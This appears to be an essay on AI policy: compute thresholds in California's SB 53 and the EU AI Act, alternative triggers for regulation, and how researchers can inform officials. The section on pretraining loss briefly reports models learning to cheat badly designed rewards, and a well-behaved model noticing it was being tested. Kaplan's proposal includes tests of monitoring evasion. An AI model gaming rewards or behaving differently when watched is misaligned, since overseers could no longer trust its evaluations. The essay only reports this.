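On 4 December 2026 Kaplan, by then Anthropic's chief science officer, reported that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 operations, and some of them had advanced the frontier. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responded to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that companies limit themselves by pretraining loss, and attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms.

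According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Kaplan said that a developer might in future stay at the frontier without any training run above 10^26 operations, even if it didn't slow its research. Compute would remain perhaps the most important resource for AI research, but companies also use it to run experiments and produce artificial data, and the threshold applies only to the compute that goes into a particular model.

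McCandlish wrote on X that people often overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models, 机器之心 reports, so the American threshold of 10^26 may have missed many of them from the start. The disclosure does not show that Claude models once exceeded the threshold and later fell below it. It also covers only one company, and OpenAI and Google may train with more compute. But whether Claude models fell below the threshold or never reached it, the result is bad for a law that relies on 10^26 to identify the most capable models.

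Kaplan's figures also show a weakness in the next relationship, between loss and capability. The AECI, Anthropic's internal index, combines many tests into one score.

| Model | Developer | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 0.904 | 127 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 140.5 |

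The companies measure loss on different texts, so only comparisons within a company are meaningful. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but score 22 points apart, and reinforcement learning explains much of the difference. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but also a lower score. A legal limit on loss set between their losses would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the stronger model.

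### Which duties still apply

Suppose a Claude model took 5 × 10^25 operations to train. The EU's duties apply in full, because the model is at five times the European threshold. In California, the duties depend partly on Anthropic's other models. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or started to train, at least one model above 10^26 operations. Anthropic already earns enough for the law's heavier duties, so they apply if it meets this definition.

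| Duty under SB 53 | If Anthropic has another model above 10^26 | If it has none |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Applies, but the framework need not cover this model | Lapses |
| Publish a report when releasing this model | Lapses | Lapses |
| Send the state summaries of risk from using this model internally | Lapses | Lapses |
| Report critical incidents involving this model | Lapses | Lapses |
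| Protect covered staff who report breaches of the law | Applies | Lapses |

These gaps come from the wording of the law. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* quotes the duty to send summaries, which covers internal use of a developer's "frontier models". A model below the threshold is not a frontier model. The RAISE Act uses the same threshold, so New York will probably have a similar gap from January.

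Anthropic is probably in the middle column. In *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" leaves room for exceptions and guessed that the Mythos and Fable models exceed 10^26. According to backslashN, McCandlish had clarified that the company's figures include reinforcement learning, so the other models stay below that threshold even under SB 53's broader way of counting.

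Little may change at first, since Anthropic publishes system cards for its models anyway. But for any model below the threshold, publishing one becomes voluntary again, and the company can change that practice as it changed its scaling policy.

The threshold could also determine whether a developer must report an accident. If a research prototype like the one in the attack on Hugging Face had used less than 10^26 operations, SB 53 would not have required its developer to report the attack, even if people had died. LawAI, a legal research institute, doubted that the actual attack met the law's definition of a critical incident, regardless of the models' size.

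### Lowering the number or replacing it

Each proposed repair changes how early a developer knows that the law applies and how easily an outsider can check.

| Trigger | When the developer knows | What a checker needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower compute threshold | Before training | Chip records, or the model's size and data | Efficiency gains erode it again |
| Pretraining loss | After pretraining | The model and an agreed test text | Misses gains from reinforcement learning |
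| Capability tests | After training | The model and skilled testers | Results depend on how testers run them |
| Revenue | At the end of the previous year | Audited accounts | Misses a rich company with little to sell |
| Research spending | When setting its budget | Accounts or records of chip use | Companies can dispute what counts |

The simplest fix is to lower the threshold. Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs for large developers since June 2026, according to 机器之心. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objects that this would burden small companies. He predicts that a draft federal bill with this threshold would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). He puts leading models at about 10^27 FLOPs, a hundred times the proposed threshold (EconoTimes, *David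 Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*).

Kaplan's disclosure came four days after that second remark and weakens it, because some leading models turned out to be less than ten times above the proposed threshold. But the worry about small companies has some basis. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys doubles about every two years, so a run that cost $7 million in 2024 would cost about $3 million by the end of 2026, which many startups can afford. A revenue floor like SB 53's would exempt them, so the objection is much stronger against a compute threshold on its own. Neither side's number would last long, because if algorithms became six times more efficient each year, they would cancel out a tenfold cut in the threshold in about 15 months.

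Pachocki prefers pretraining loss because it sums up broad ability in one figure and is available before the riskier stage of training begins. Loss also reflects improvements in algorithms, which compute does not. Kaplan uses it for forecasting but thinks it would make a poor legal limit. A company could make its loss look worse without harming the finished product, for example by changing how it ends pretraining. A limit on pretraining could also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. Anthropic tested four models that had similar later training, and those with stronger pretraining misbehaved less. Kaplan treats this result as preliminary, partly because the best-behaved model was also the most likely to notice that it was in a test.

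Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that the evaluator METR found another reason for caution. OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, but its models' measured capabilities have not sped up to match. A limit based on the earlier relationship between loss and capabilities would now be set at the wrong level.

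### Testing capability

Capability tests come closer to what legislators care about. But some tests described by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, resemble the novice biology trial, which took months and was still inconclusive. A company also cannot use capability tests to find out before training whether the law will apply, so these tests could not have triggered the security measures that Heim and Koessler wanted in place during training.

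A combined index is quicker, but its results depend on the settings. Anthropic's index tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public one, which makes the comparison unfair to OpenAI. A legal test would have to specify the tools, the time limit and the number of attempts, and these would need revising as models changed. Kaplan argues that a company trying to cheat its way to a low score would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results, and an auditor could catch the lie.

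Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises a more basic objection, that no measure of AI capability has units of constant size. A five-point gain at the bottom of an index may be a much smaller improvement than the same gain at the top. This is a serious problem for a rule that limits how many points a company may gain in a year. It matters less for a threshold, which only requires that models above it are generally more capable than those below.

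Kaplan's own proposal keeps loss as an early warning and adds capability scores, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would check the results. Combining these measures would miss less than relying on any single number, but it would also make it harder for companies to predict what the law required and for courts to decide whether a company had complied.

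### Regulating the company

Revenue is the easiest trigger to check. SB 53 already uses it, but only for companies that have also crossed the compute threshold. If large revenue were enough on its own for a company that trains general-purpose models, the law would cover Anthropic and its research prototypes regardless of its training runs. But the duties would also extend to a large company's harmless models, and the law would not cover a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no product.

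A spending trigger would cover that laboratory. Accountants can count salaries and chip rental, but someone has to decide which of those costs were for AI research. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a way to do this for compute. Each company would log all its chip use, with details of every job, and classify each job as capabilities research or something else. They consider a basic version of this log too easy to cheat, but argue that stricter auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried to mislead the auditors. They designed the method to verify a slowdown, where small errors matter. For a spending trigger, the same error would matter only if a company's spending was close to the threshold.

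### Who can change the number

Legislators can also let another body update the threshold. The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to change it as algorithms and hardware improve, unless the European Parliament or the member states object within three months. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and a company whose model is above it can argue that the model poses none. A model below 10^25 can therefore face the full duties, but its developer cannot be sure in advance. To limit that uncertainty, a regulator could apply each new threshold only to training runs that start after it is announced.

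Under California's SB 53, the Department of Technology may advise on changing which companies the law covers, but the Legislature has to pass the change, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. The Carnegie report by Ziosi and others treats the choice of companies as one of the main decisions still facing the state. In November, the Governor of California announced next steps on mandatory standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The announcement gives legislators an occasion to revisit that choice.

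Whoever sets the compute threshold needs to know how much compute companies use. SB 53 does not require developers to report training compute for models below the threshold, so the state could not have learned from its own reports that most new Claude models were below it. Requiring large companies to report training compute for every model they train would add little work, since they already estimate it when they plan a training run.

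## How can researchers inform policymakers, and what has been shown to work?

An official revising a compute threshold needs to know how quickly training methods are improving. Researchers have estimates, but the official may never see them, or may see them only after making the decision. The best experiments on getting research to officials come from fields outside AI, including tax collection, city government and child welfare.

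### A tax letter in Brazil

Brazilian mayors can change many local policies on their own authority, which makes it easier to see whether research influences those policies. For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues worked with a national association of municipalities at its 2016 convention for incoming mayors. They randomly invited 881 of 1,818 mayors to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. The presenter showed a sample letter, explained how much such letters had raised payments in earlier trials, and handed out a short summary.

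Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities. Of the municipalities whose mayors were not invited, 32 per cent used reminders. Attending the session raised that share by about 10 percentage points. Only 38 per cent of the invited mayors came, so the average gain across all invited mayors' municipalities was about 4 points. The estimate for those who attended has a standard error of 5.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 20 points.

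Finance staff in the same municipalities also estimated the letters' effect more accurately afterward, so the information spread beyond the mayors. But Hjort and colleagues had picked an easy case, because the letters are cheap and uncontroversial. The experiment also cannot show whether the mayors needed the evidence or would have followed a recommendation without it from people they trusted.

In a separate experiment, 764 local officials could trade prize-draw tickets for the result of a study on early childhood programmes. On average they gave up tickets worth about $36. They trusted large studies more than small ones. About a quarter did not change their minds after seeing a result. Indifference to research was therefore not the main obstacle for most of the officials.

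### How officials weigh a new result

Someone who reasons well should change their mind more for a precise study than for a vague one. For simple cases, statisticians write the rule as

new belief = old belief + *k* × (study result − old belief)

where *k* is the variance of the old belief divided by the sum of that variance and the study's. Variance measures uncertainty. Suppose an official expects a school meals programme to raise enrolment by 2 points, with a variance of 4, and a study finds 6 points. If the study's variance is 1, *k* is 0.8 and the official should now expect 5.2 points. If the study's variance is 16, *k* is only 0.2 and the new estimate should be 2.8.

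Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, tested how closely people follow this rule. Their 400 participants came from workshops and offices of two development banks. About a fifth were policymakers, and the rest were researchers or staff of aid organisations. Participants gave their expectations for a programme, saw hypothetical study results, and then gave their expectations again.

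They paid too little attention to how precise the results were, and changed their expectations more when results were better than expected than when they were worse. In this setting, the two biases could lead someone to expect an effect almost 10 per cent larger than the rule implies, and to give a range of likely effects that was 31 per cent too narrow. The researchers in the sample were no less biased than the policymakers, but the policymakers started out expecting programmes to work better and were surer of it, despite knowing less about them.

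Hjort and colleagues found no preference for good news among the Brazilian officials, though their estimate for the larger studies was imprecise. If the bias toward good news does extend to AI, officials will be too quick to believe that a safeguard works and too slow to believe that it fails.

Vivalt and Coville also found that showing a study's sample size is a partial remedy. Participants took more account of precision when they saw the sample size than when they saw the equivalent confidence interval. A briefing on the novice biology trial should therefore state early how many people took part and how few finished the core tasks.

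### What cities did with their own results

A government that runs its own experiment has local, relevant evidence, and its staff know the result. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2023) followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 American cities had run with a team of behavioural scientists. The trials tested low-cost messages, mostly letters and emails, such as a simpler notice about an unpaid fine. The team modified a message the city already sent in 21 trials and introduced a new one in the other 52. The cities later adopted a tested message in 27 per cent of cases.

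| Feature of the trial | Adopted if yes | Adopted if no |
|---|---|---|
| The city already sent a similar message before the trial | 67% | 12% |
| The city's contact for the trial still worked there | 33% | 19% |
| The city had a larger population | 32% | 22% |
| The result was positive and statistically significant | 30% | 25% |

The strength of the evidence made little difference to whether cities adopted a message. They adopted 38 per cent of the messages in the top third by effect size and 17 per cent of those in the bottom third, but that gap could be due to chance. Whether the city already sent a message mattered far more. Adoption was 55 percentage points higher when it did, while academics and behavioural scientists had expected a difference of 11 points.

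DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the gap to inertia. When a city already sends a letter every month, someone only has to replace the wording, but a letter that the experiment introduced needs a person, a budget and a decision to continue. The cities did not choose at random which trials would use an existing letter, so departments with existing letters might simply have been better run. But the gap was just as large between trials within the same city, and similar for emails, which cost almost nothing to send.

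If the cities had kept every message that worked, the measures they were trying to improve would have risen by an average of 2.7 percentage points instead of 0.89. When asked what would help them adopt more of these messages, city staff ranked priority from their leaders highest and stronger evidence and reminders lowest.

### Bringing researchers and congressional offices together

In *Lawmakers Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, Crowley, Scott and colleagues tested a more demanding approach with the US Congress in 2019. The trial covered 96 offices and 226 researchers, and dealt with child and family policy. Trained staff asked each office in the intervention group what it was working on and needed to know. They then arranged meetings with researchers in that subject, whom they had coached on how Congress works and on lobbying rules. The other offices received publicly available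 research material.

Over six months, the offices introduced 405 bills on children and families, 108 of which contained language about research. About 23 per cent more of the offices in the intervention group than in the control group introduced at least one bill with such language. The intervention offices were no more likely to introduce a bill on children and families, so the programme seems to have changed the content of the bills.

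The offices that met researchers also rated research 7 per cent more valuable for understanding issues, the gradual kind of use that Carol Weiss described, but no more valuable for making specific decisions. The researchers benefited too. Contact with policymakers fell during the trial among researchers in the control group, but did not fall significantly among those in the programme.

The trial measured bills introduced, not laws passed. Its definition of research language included calls for new studies, so a bill that only commissioned a report could count as a success. Crowley and Scott (2023), in *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together*, argue that the quality of research language matters as well as its presence, and look separately at bills that name a type of study, such as a randomised trial.

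### How much applies to AI

The finding on inertia probably applies best, because any public office finds it easier to edit a form than to create one. California's Office of Emergency Services already has to collect reports of AI incidents. A researcher who thinks these reports should list the tools an agent could use might get a question about them added to the form in months, whereas a new reporting law would take years and could fail.

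The Brazilian result is a weaker guide to AI policy. A mayor could order the tax letters without anyone else's approval and no industry opposed them, whereas an AI bill needs a majority and faces organised lobbying. The mayors were also told about a policy that worked, while most AI safety findings describe how a model behaves and leave officials to work out which policy would help. Some AI decisions are closer to the one the mayors faced, such as an agency's choice of what to ask companies that want to sell it software.

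AI findings also go out of date faster than findings about reminder letters, so it helps for researchers to speak to officials regularly and correct old results. The trial in Congress is the best evidence that this contact is worth the effort, though the issue it covered had no equivalent of the AI companies' super PACs.

### Two collaborations on technology policy

NIST, the US standards agency, launched the US AI Safety Institute Consortium in February 2024. More than 200 companies, universities and civil society groups joined to help the institute develop guidance on testing AI. Data & Society's *Public Technology Leadership Collaborative* describes a network of the same name that connects more than 500 scholars, practitioners and officials, matches officials with experts, and helps officials respond quickly to policy questions.

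In *Troubling translation*, Oduro, Marwick and colleagues (2025) conclude that influence depends on building relationships and on learning how academics, officials and practitioners work differently, and that "translating" findings into simpler language for policymakers, as researchers are often told to do, is not enough. They also recommend existing government schemes for bringing in researchers, which many academics have never heard of.

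Three of the study's four writers had worked on the projects they describe. Oduro managed Data & Society's work with the institute, Charley Johnson had led the Collaborative, and Erie Meyer sits on its steering committee. Insiders notice things an outside observer would miss, but they also have reason to judge their own work favorably. The study also had no comparison group.

The congressional trial supports their view with a stronger design, because it compared offices that had personal contact with control offices that received written material. But the programme combined meetings with coaching and an assessment of each office's needs, so the trial cannot show how much the relationships contributed. Guillot-Wright and Oliver, who evaluated the programme as part of the trial, say more evidence is needed on how such relationships form and what they achieve.

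Relationships also depend on who is in office. The Institute for Advanced Study's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Listening Session with Academic and Civil Society Leaders* (2024) records a session in September 2024 at which academics and civil society leaders advised the US institute's leaders and staff. Four months later President Trump took office and revoked the order that had led to the institute's creation. In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST had deleted "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of consortium members, and had asked them to work on reducing "ideological bias" instead. Adoption in the American cities was also less common when the contact had left.

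### California's path from SB 1047 to SB 53

When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, he announced that he had asked leading academics to help the state find a different approach. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment led the working group, and Rishi Bommasani was one of its main writers. The group published a draft in March 2025, took comments, and released the final *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June.

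Scott Wiener had introduced SB 53 early that year as a narrower bill, mainly about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July, three weeks after the final report came out, he added disclosure and incident-reporting requirements that drew on the report. Newsom signed the bill exactly a year after the veto.

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | Expert report | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|---|
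| Preventing catastrophe | Reasonable care, a way to shut models down, no release if the risk was unreasonable | Not among its recommendations | Left out |
| Public disclosure | A redacted safety plan | Safety, security, testing, data sources and effects after release | Mainly safety, security and testing |
| Outside assessment | Yearly audits | Outside evaluation, with legal protection for researchers | Companies describe any assessors they use |
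| Whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Broad protection, possibly including contractors | Some employees |
| Incidents | Reports within 72 hours | Reports from developers and, voluntarily, from users | Reports within 15 days, narrowly defined |
| Companies covered | Set by compute and training cost | Set by several measures, not compute alone | Set by compute and revenue |

The disclosure provisions remained the most intact, perhaps because the largest developers were already publishing much of what the law requires. The legislature weakened outside assessment the most, removing audits to satisfy opponents. The experts influenced which subjects the bill covered, but bargaining determined how strict it would be on each.

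The report's influence is unusually easy to trace, because the opening of SB 53 credits the working group by name. It is harder to say how much difference the report made, since Newsom might have signed so mild a bill, which Anthropic had endorsed, without it. The report did make a second veto harder to defend, because he had asked for empirical evidence and now had a report by his own experts. When he commissioned the study, a sceptic could have seen it as a way to put off a decision.

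### The channels open to a researcher

Few researchers will get a call from a governor. The more common routes differ a great deal in how much time they take.

| Channel | Researcher's time | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Written reply to a consultation | Days, within a window that is often 30 to 60 days | The wording of guidance or rules already in draft |
| Testimony to a committee | Days to prepare, often five minutes to speak | What legislators ask about, and the public record |
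| Fellowship or secondment | One to two years | Many small decisions inside one office |
| Job at a government institute | Years | How the government tests models, and sometimes the models |
| Standards body | Often about three years per standard | What counts as complying with a law |
| Expert panel | Several months to more than a year | The facts that officials treat as settled |

Anyone can reply to a consultation, and the agency has already decided to write something, so a reply can amend an existing draft, much as the cities amended existing letters. In a February 2024 reply, Data & Society urged NIST to apply sociotechnical research methods in its guidance on generative AI, arguing that they can expose discrimination that purely quantitative tests miss. But agencies can receive hundreds of replies and rarely explain which ones influenced their decisions. Staff have less work to do when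 a reply proposes new wording for a specific paragraph than when it makes a general argument.

Testimony gets more attention, but committees choose their witnesses, usually at short notice and often through staff who know them. A researcher who has never spoken to the staff is unlikely to be invited.

A 1970 US law lets academics join a federal agency for up to two years without going through normal hiring, as the Partnership for Public Service's *Intergovernmental Personnel Act Hiring and Placement* explains. One person on such an assignment directed the White House's National AI Initiative Office. *Talent exchanges for state governments*, from the Stanford research institute SIEPR, surveyed all 50 states and found that they generally lack a comparable program. That is a serious gap in AI policy, because states have passed the frontier safety laws and Congress has not. Academics who cannot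 leave for two years can use a sabbatical or work as consultants, both of which the Federation of American Scientists' *Working with academics* lists as options for agencies.

Government institutes offer the quickest way to turn a finding into a change in a model. According to the think tank CEPA, the British institute found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all before releasing the model. No legislature was involved, but OpenAI had to grant access and agree to make the changes, so the method works only for problems that a developer is willing to fix.

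Standards bodies get little public attention, but the EU's AI Act relies heavily on them. A company that follows an official European standard is presumed to meet the matching legal duty, so the people who write the standard largely decide what the duty means in practice. The work is slow and mostly unpaid, which favours companies that can afford to send staff. The European Commission set a deadline of April 2025 for the standards supporting the Act, and the responsible committee missed it.

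Expert panels reach the most senior readers but usually give the least advice on what to do. About 100 experts contributed to the first full International AI Safety Report, which made no policy recommendations (Ali, *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*). California's panel was more closely tied to a particular decision, because the governor had asked for advice on one.

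### Research that makes rules workable

Some research helps officials carry out a policy they already want. Anka Reuel, Ben Bucknall and colleagues call this technical AI governance. Their 2024 catalogue, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, sorts unsolved problems by task and by whether they concern data, computing hardware, models or their use.

| Task | An unsolved problem | Who could use the answer |
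|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Testing a model in a way that predicts its behaviour in use | A government institute |
| Access | Letting outsiders study a model without exposing its weights or users' data | An auditor |
| Verification | Checking a developer's claims about how it trained a model | An agency enforcing a compute threshold |
| Security | Protecting weights against theft | An official setting a security standard |
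| Operationalisation | Turning a phrase such as "adequate safeguards" into something a company can measure | A standards body |
| Monitoring | Tracking how people use AI and what harm follows | An office that collects incident reports |

Work of this kind avoids some of the difficulties in the experiments, because officials already believe the subject matters. Verification is a good example. A treaty or law that limits training runs needs inspectors who can tell whether a data centre is training a large model or serving customers, without seeing the company's secrets. If researchers found a reliable method, governments could consider agreements that they cannot enforce today.

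Better tools don't make people willing to use them, and the catalogue warns against expecting technology to solve political problems. The tools can also narrow the debate to what engineers can measure. A 2024 policy brief by Data & Society argues that governments also need people trained in the humanities and social sciences, because accountable systems depend on more than technical fixes. For example, an auditor with full access to a hiring model would still need someone who understands how managers use its scores.

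### Should NeurIPS lead a scientific consensus?

Officials often hear that experts disagree about AI, and have no easy way to find out where they agree. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) proposes that NeurIPS, the field's largest conference, take on the job of establishing this. It drew more than 16,000 people in person in 2024 and received over 25,000 submissions the following year. Researchers already produce evidence and the International AI Safety Report summarises it, but in Bommasani's view no established body forms a scientific consensus about it for AI policy.

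He argues that a consensus process must be legitimate, meaning open to scientists and reflective of their expertise, and credible, meaning that outsiders can trust that nobody pressured the scientists. NeurIPS has the attendance to make such a process legitimate and the reputation to make it credible. He argues that international summits are too political. In 2023 the US vice president went to Britain to discuss threats to humanity, but in 2025 a new vice president told the Paris summit, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety".

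Bommasani recommends small pilots at NeurIPS based on the practices of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations created in 1988. Governments and organisations nominate experts to the IPCC, and a bureau selects authors from different regions and disciplines. The authors meet repeatedly and try to reach agreement by discussion instead of voting. When they can't agree, the report uses fixed terms for how likely something is and records the dissent.

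The most obvious objection is that NeurIPS depends heavily on funding from the AI industry, whose employees attend in large numbers and help run the conference. Bommasani acknowledges this and thinks the conference can manage it the way it handles conflicts of interest in peer review. But this would be harder to manage, because a reviewer with a conflict can step aside from one paper, while almost everyone with recent experience of training frontier models would have a stake in a statement about a rule for all frontier developers.

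The IPCC's pace is another difficulty. It has produced six reports in 37 years. At that pace, a report begun when GPT-4 was released in 2023 would be finished in 2029. Climate scientists also study a system that obeys stable physical laws. IAPS's *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* notes that AI's effects are harder to measure and predict, and more entangled in rivalry between states.

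Bommasani expects critics to say that AI researchers disagree too much and that policy is not the conference's business. He rejects both complaints, and he isn't asking researchers to agree on everything. His proposal is most convincing for narrow factual questions that machine learning researchers are trained to answer, such as how fast the compute needed for a given capability is falling. A short annual statement on that question, with a range and a record of dissent, would have been useful to California. The proposal is least convincing for choosing which rule to adopt, because that requires knowledge of law, economics and public administration that few people at the conference have.

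### Advice and advocacy

Researchers who reach an official have to decide how far to go beyond the facts. In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. describes four roles they can take. The compute threshold illustrates each one.

| Role | What the researcher does about the threshold |
|---|---|
| Pure scientist | Publishes an estimate of how fast algorithms improve, and leaves it there |
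| Science arbiter | Answers an official's question about how much compute a given capability now takes |
| Issue advocate | Argues for lowering the threshold to 10^25 |
| Honest broker | Explains the choice between a lower number, a revenue trigger and capability tests, and what each would miss |

Pielke thinks all four are legitimate. He mainly objects to "stealth" advocates, who present their preferred policy as if the science required it. A researcher who says that the efficiency estimates prove the threshold must be 10^25 is doing this, because the estimates don't show how much burden on small companies is acceptable.

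The right role depends on the dispute. When a tornado is coming, everyone wants to survive, so an arbiter who says where it is heading can settle what to do. When people disagree about values, as they do about abortion, more facts will not end the argument, and Pielke recommends open advocacy or honest brokering. AI policy contains both kinds of dispute. Even an honest broker has to decide which options to list, and leaving out either a ban or the option of doing nothing favours one side. Pielke considers committees better suited to the role than individuals, partly because their members can catch each other's omissions.

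Researchers often fear that advocacy will damage their credibility. In a 2017 experiment by John Kotcher and colleagues, more than 1,200 Americans read posts by a fictional climate scientist. Calling for action on climate change mostly did not harm the scientist's credibility, but recommending new nuclear power plants did. Taking sides between parties seems riskier. Floyd Zhang reported in 2023 that Trump supporters trusted the journal *Nature* much less after learning that it had endorsed Joe Biden. Both studies surveyed the public, so officials may react differently. But a researcher can support a specific rule without supporting a candidate, and keeping the two separate has become more important now that two AI super PAC networks are spending against each other. A simple way to do this is to offer the same briefing to both parties' staff.

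Financial ties create suspicion on every side. Fei-Fei Li publicly opposed SB 1047 before she helped lead California's expert group, and her start-up's investors included Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that had campaigned against the bill. Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety sponsored SB 1047, had co-founded a company that critics said could profit from the testing it required, and he gave up his stake. In 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, whose main funder had invested in Anthropic, was paying for fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices. These ties don't show that anyone's advice was wrong, but an official who hears of one from an adviser's opponent will wonder what else the adviser left out, so it is better for advisers to disclose them first.

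Government institutes avoid some conflicts of interest by paying researchers themselves. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) describes the British institute's staff as working away from the conflicts they would face in industry. The institutes still rely on companies for access to models before release, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with those companies.

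### Taking one finding to the people who can use it

Suppose a researcher wants hospitals to act on the finding by Srinivasan and colleagues that a team of AI agents can miss more sepsis cases than a single agent running the same model. The experiments on research uptake suggest roughly the following sequence of steps.

1. Repeat the test on models from other companies. All five in the original study came from Anthropic, so a hospital that buys from someone else could reasonably ignore the result.
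2. Find someone who can act on it and a document that person already uses. A hospital group's purchasing form may already ask how a supplier tested its product. Adding a question on whether the test used the same arrangement of agents as the hospital will use is much easier than starting a new review process.
3. Talk to the purchasing staff before writing anything. They know when the form is next due for revision, who has to approve it and what would make the question impractical.
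4. Write one page. Start with the number of runs, then give the gap for each model, including the one with almost no gap, and end with a draft of the question that staff can paste into the form.
5. Say who paid for the research, and separate the finding from the recommendation. The experiment can show that teams of agents need their own tests, but not how much a hospital should spend on them.
6. Get to know a second person in the office, in case the first one leaves.
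7. Check a year later whether the question is still on the form and whether any answer has changed a purchase. If newer models no longer show the gap, tell the staff, even if they then drop the question.

If asking the question reveals a bad product, the researcher will have more than a laboratory result to offer at the state health department's next consultation.
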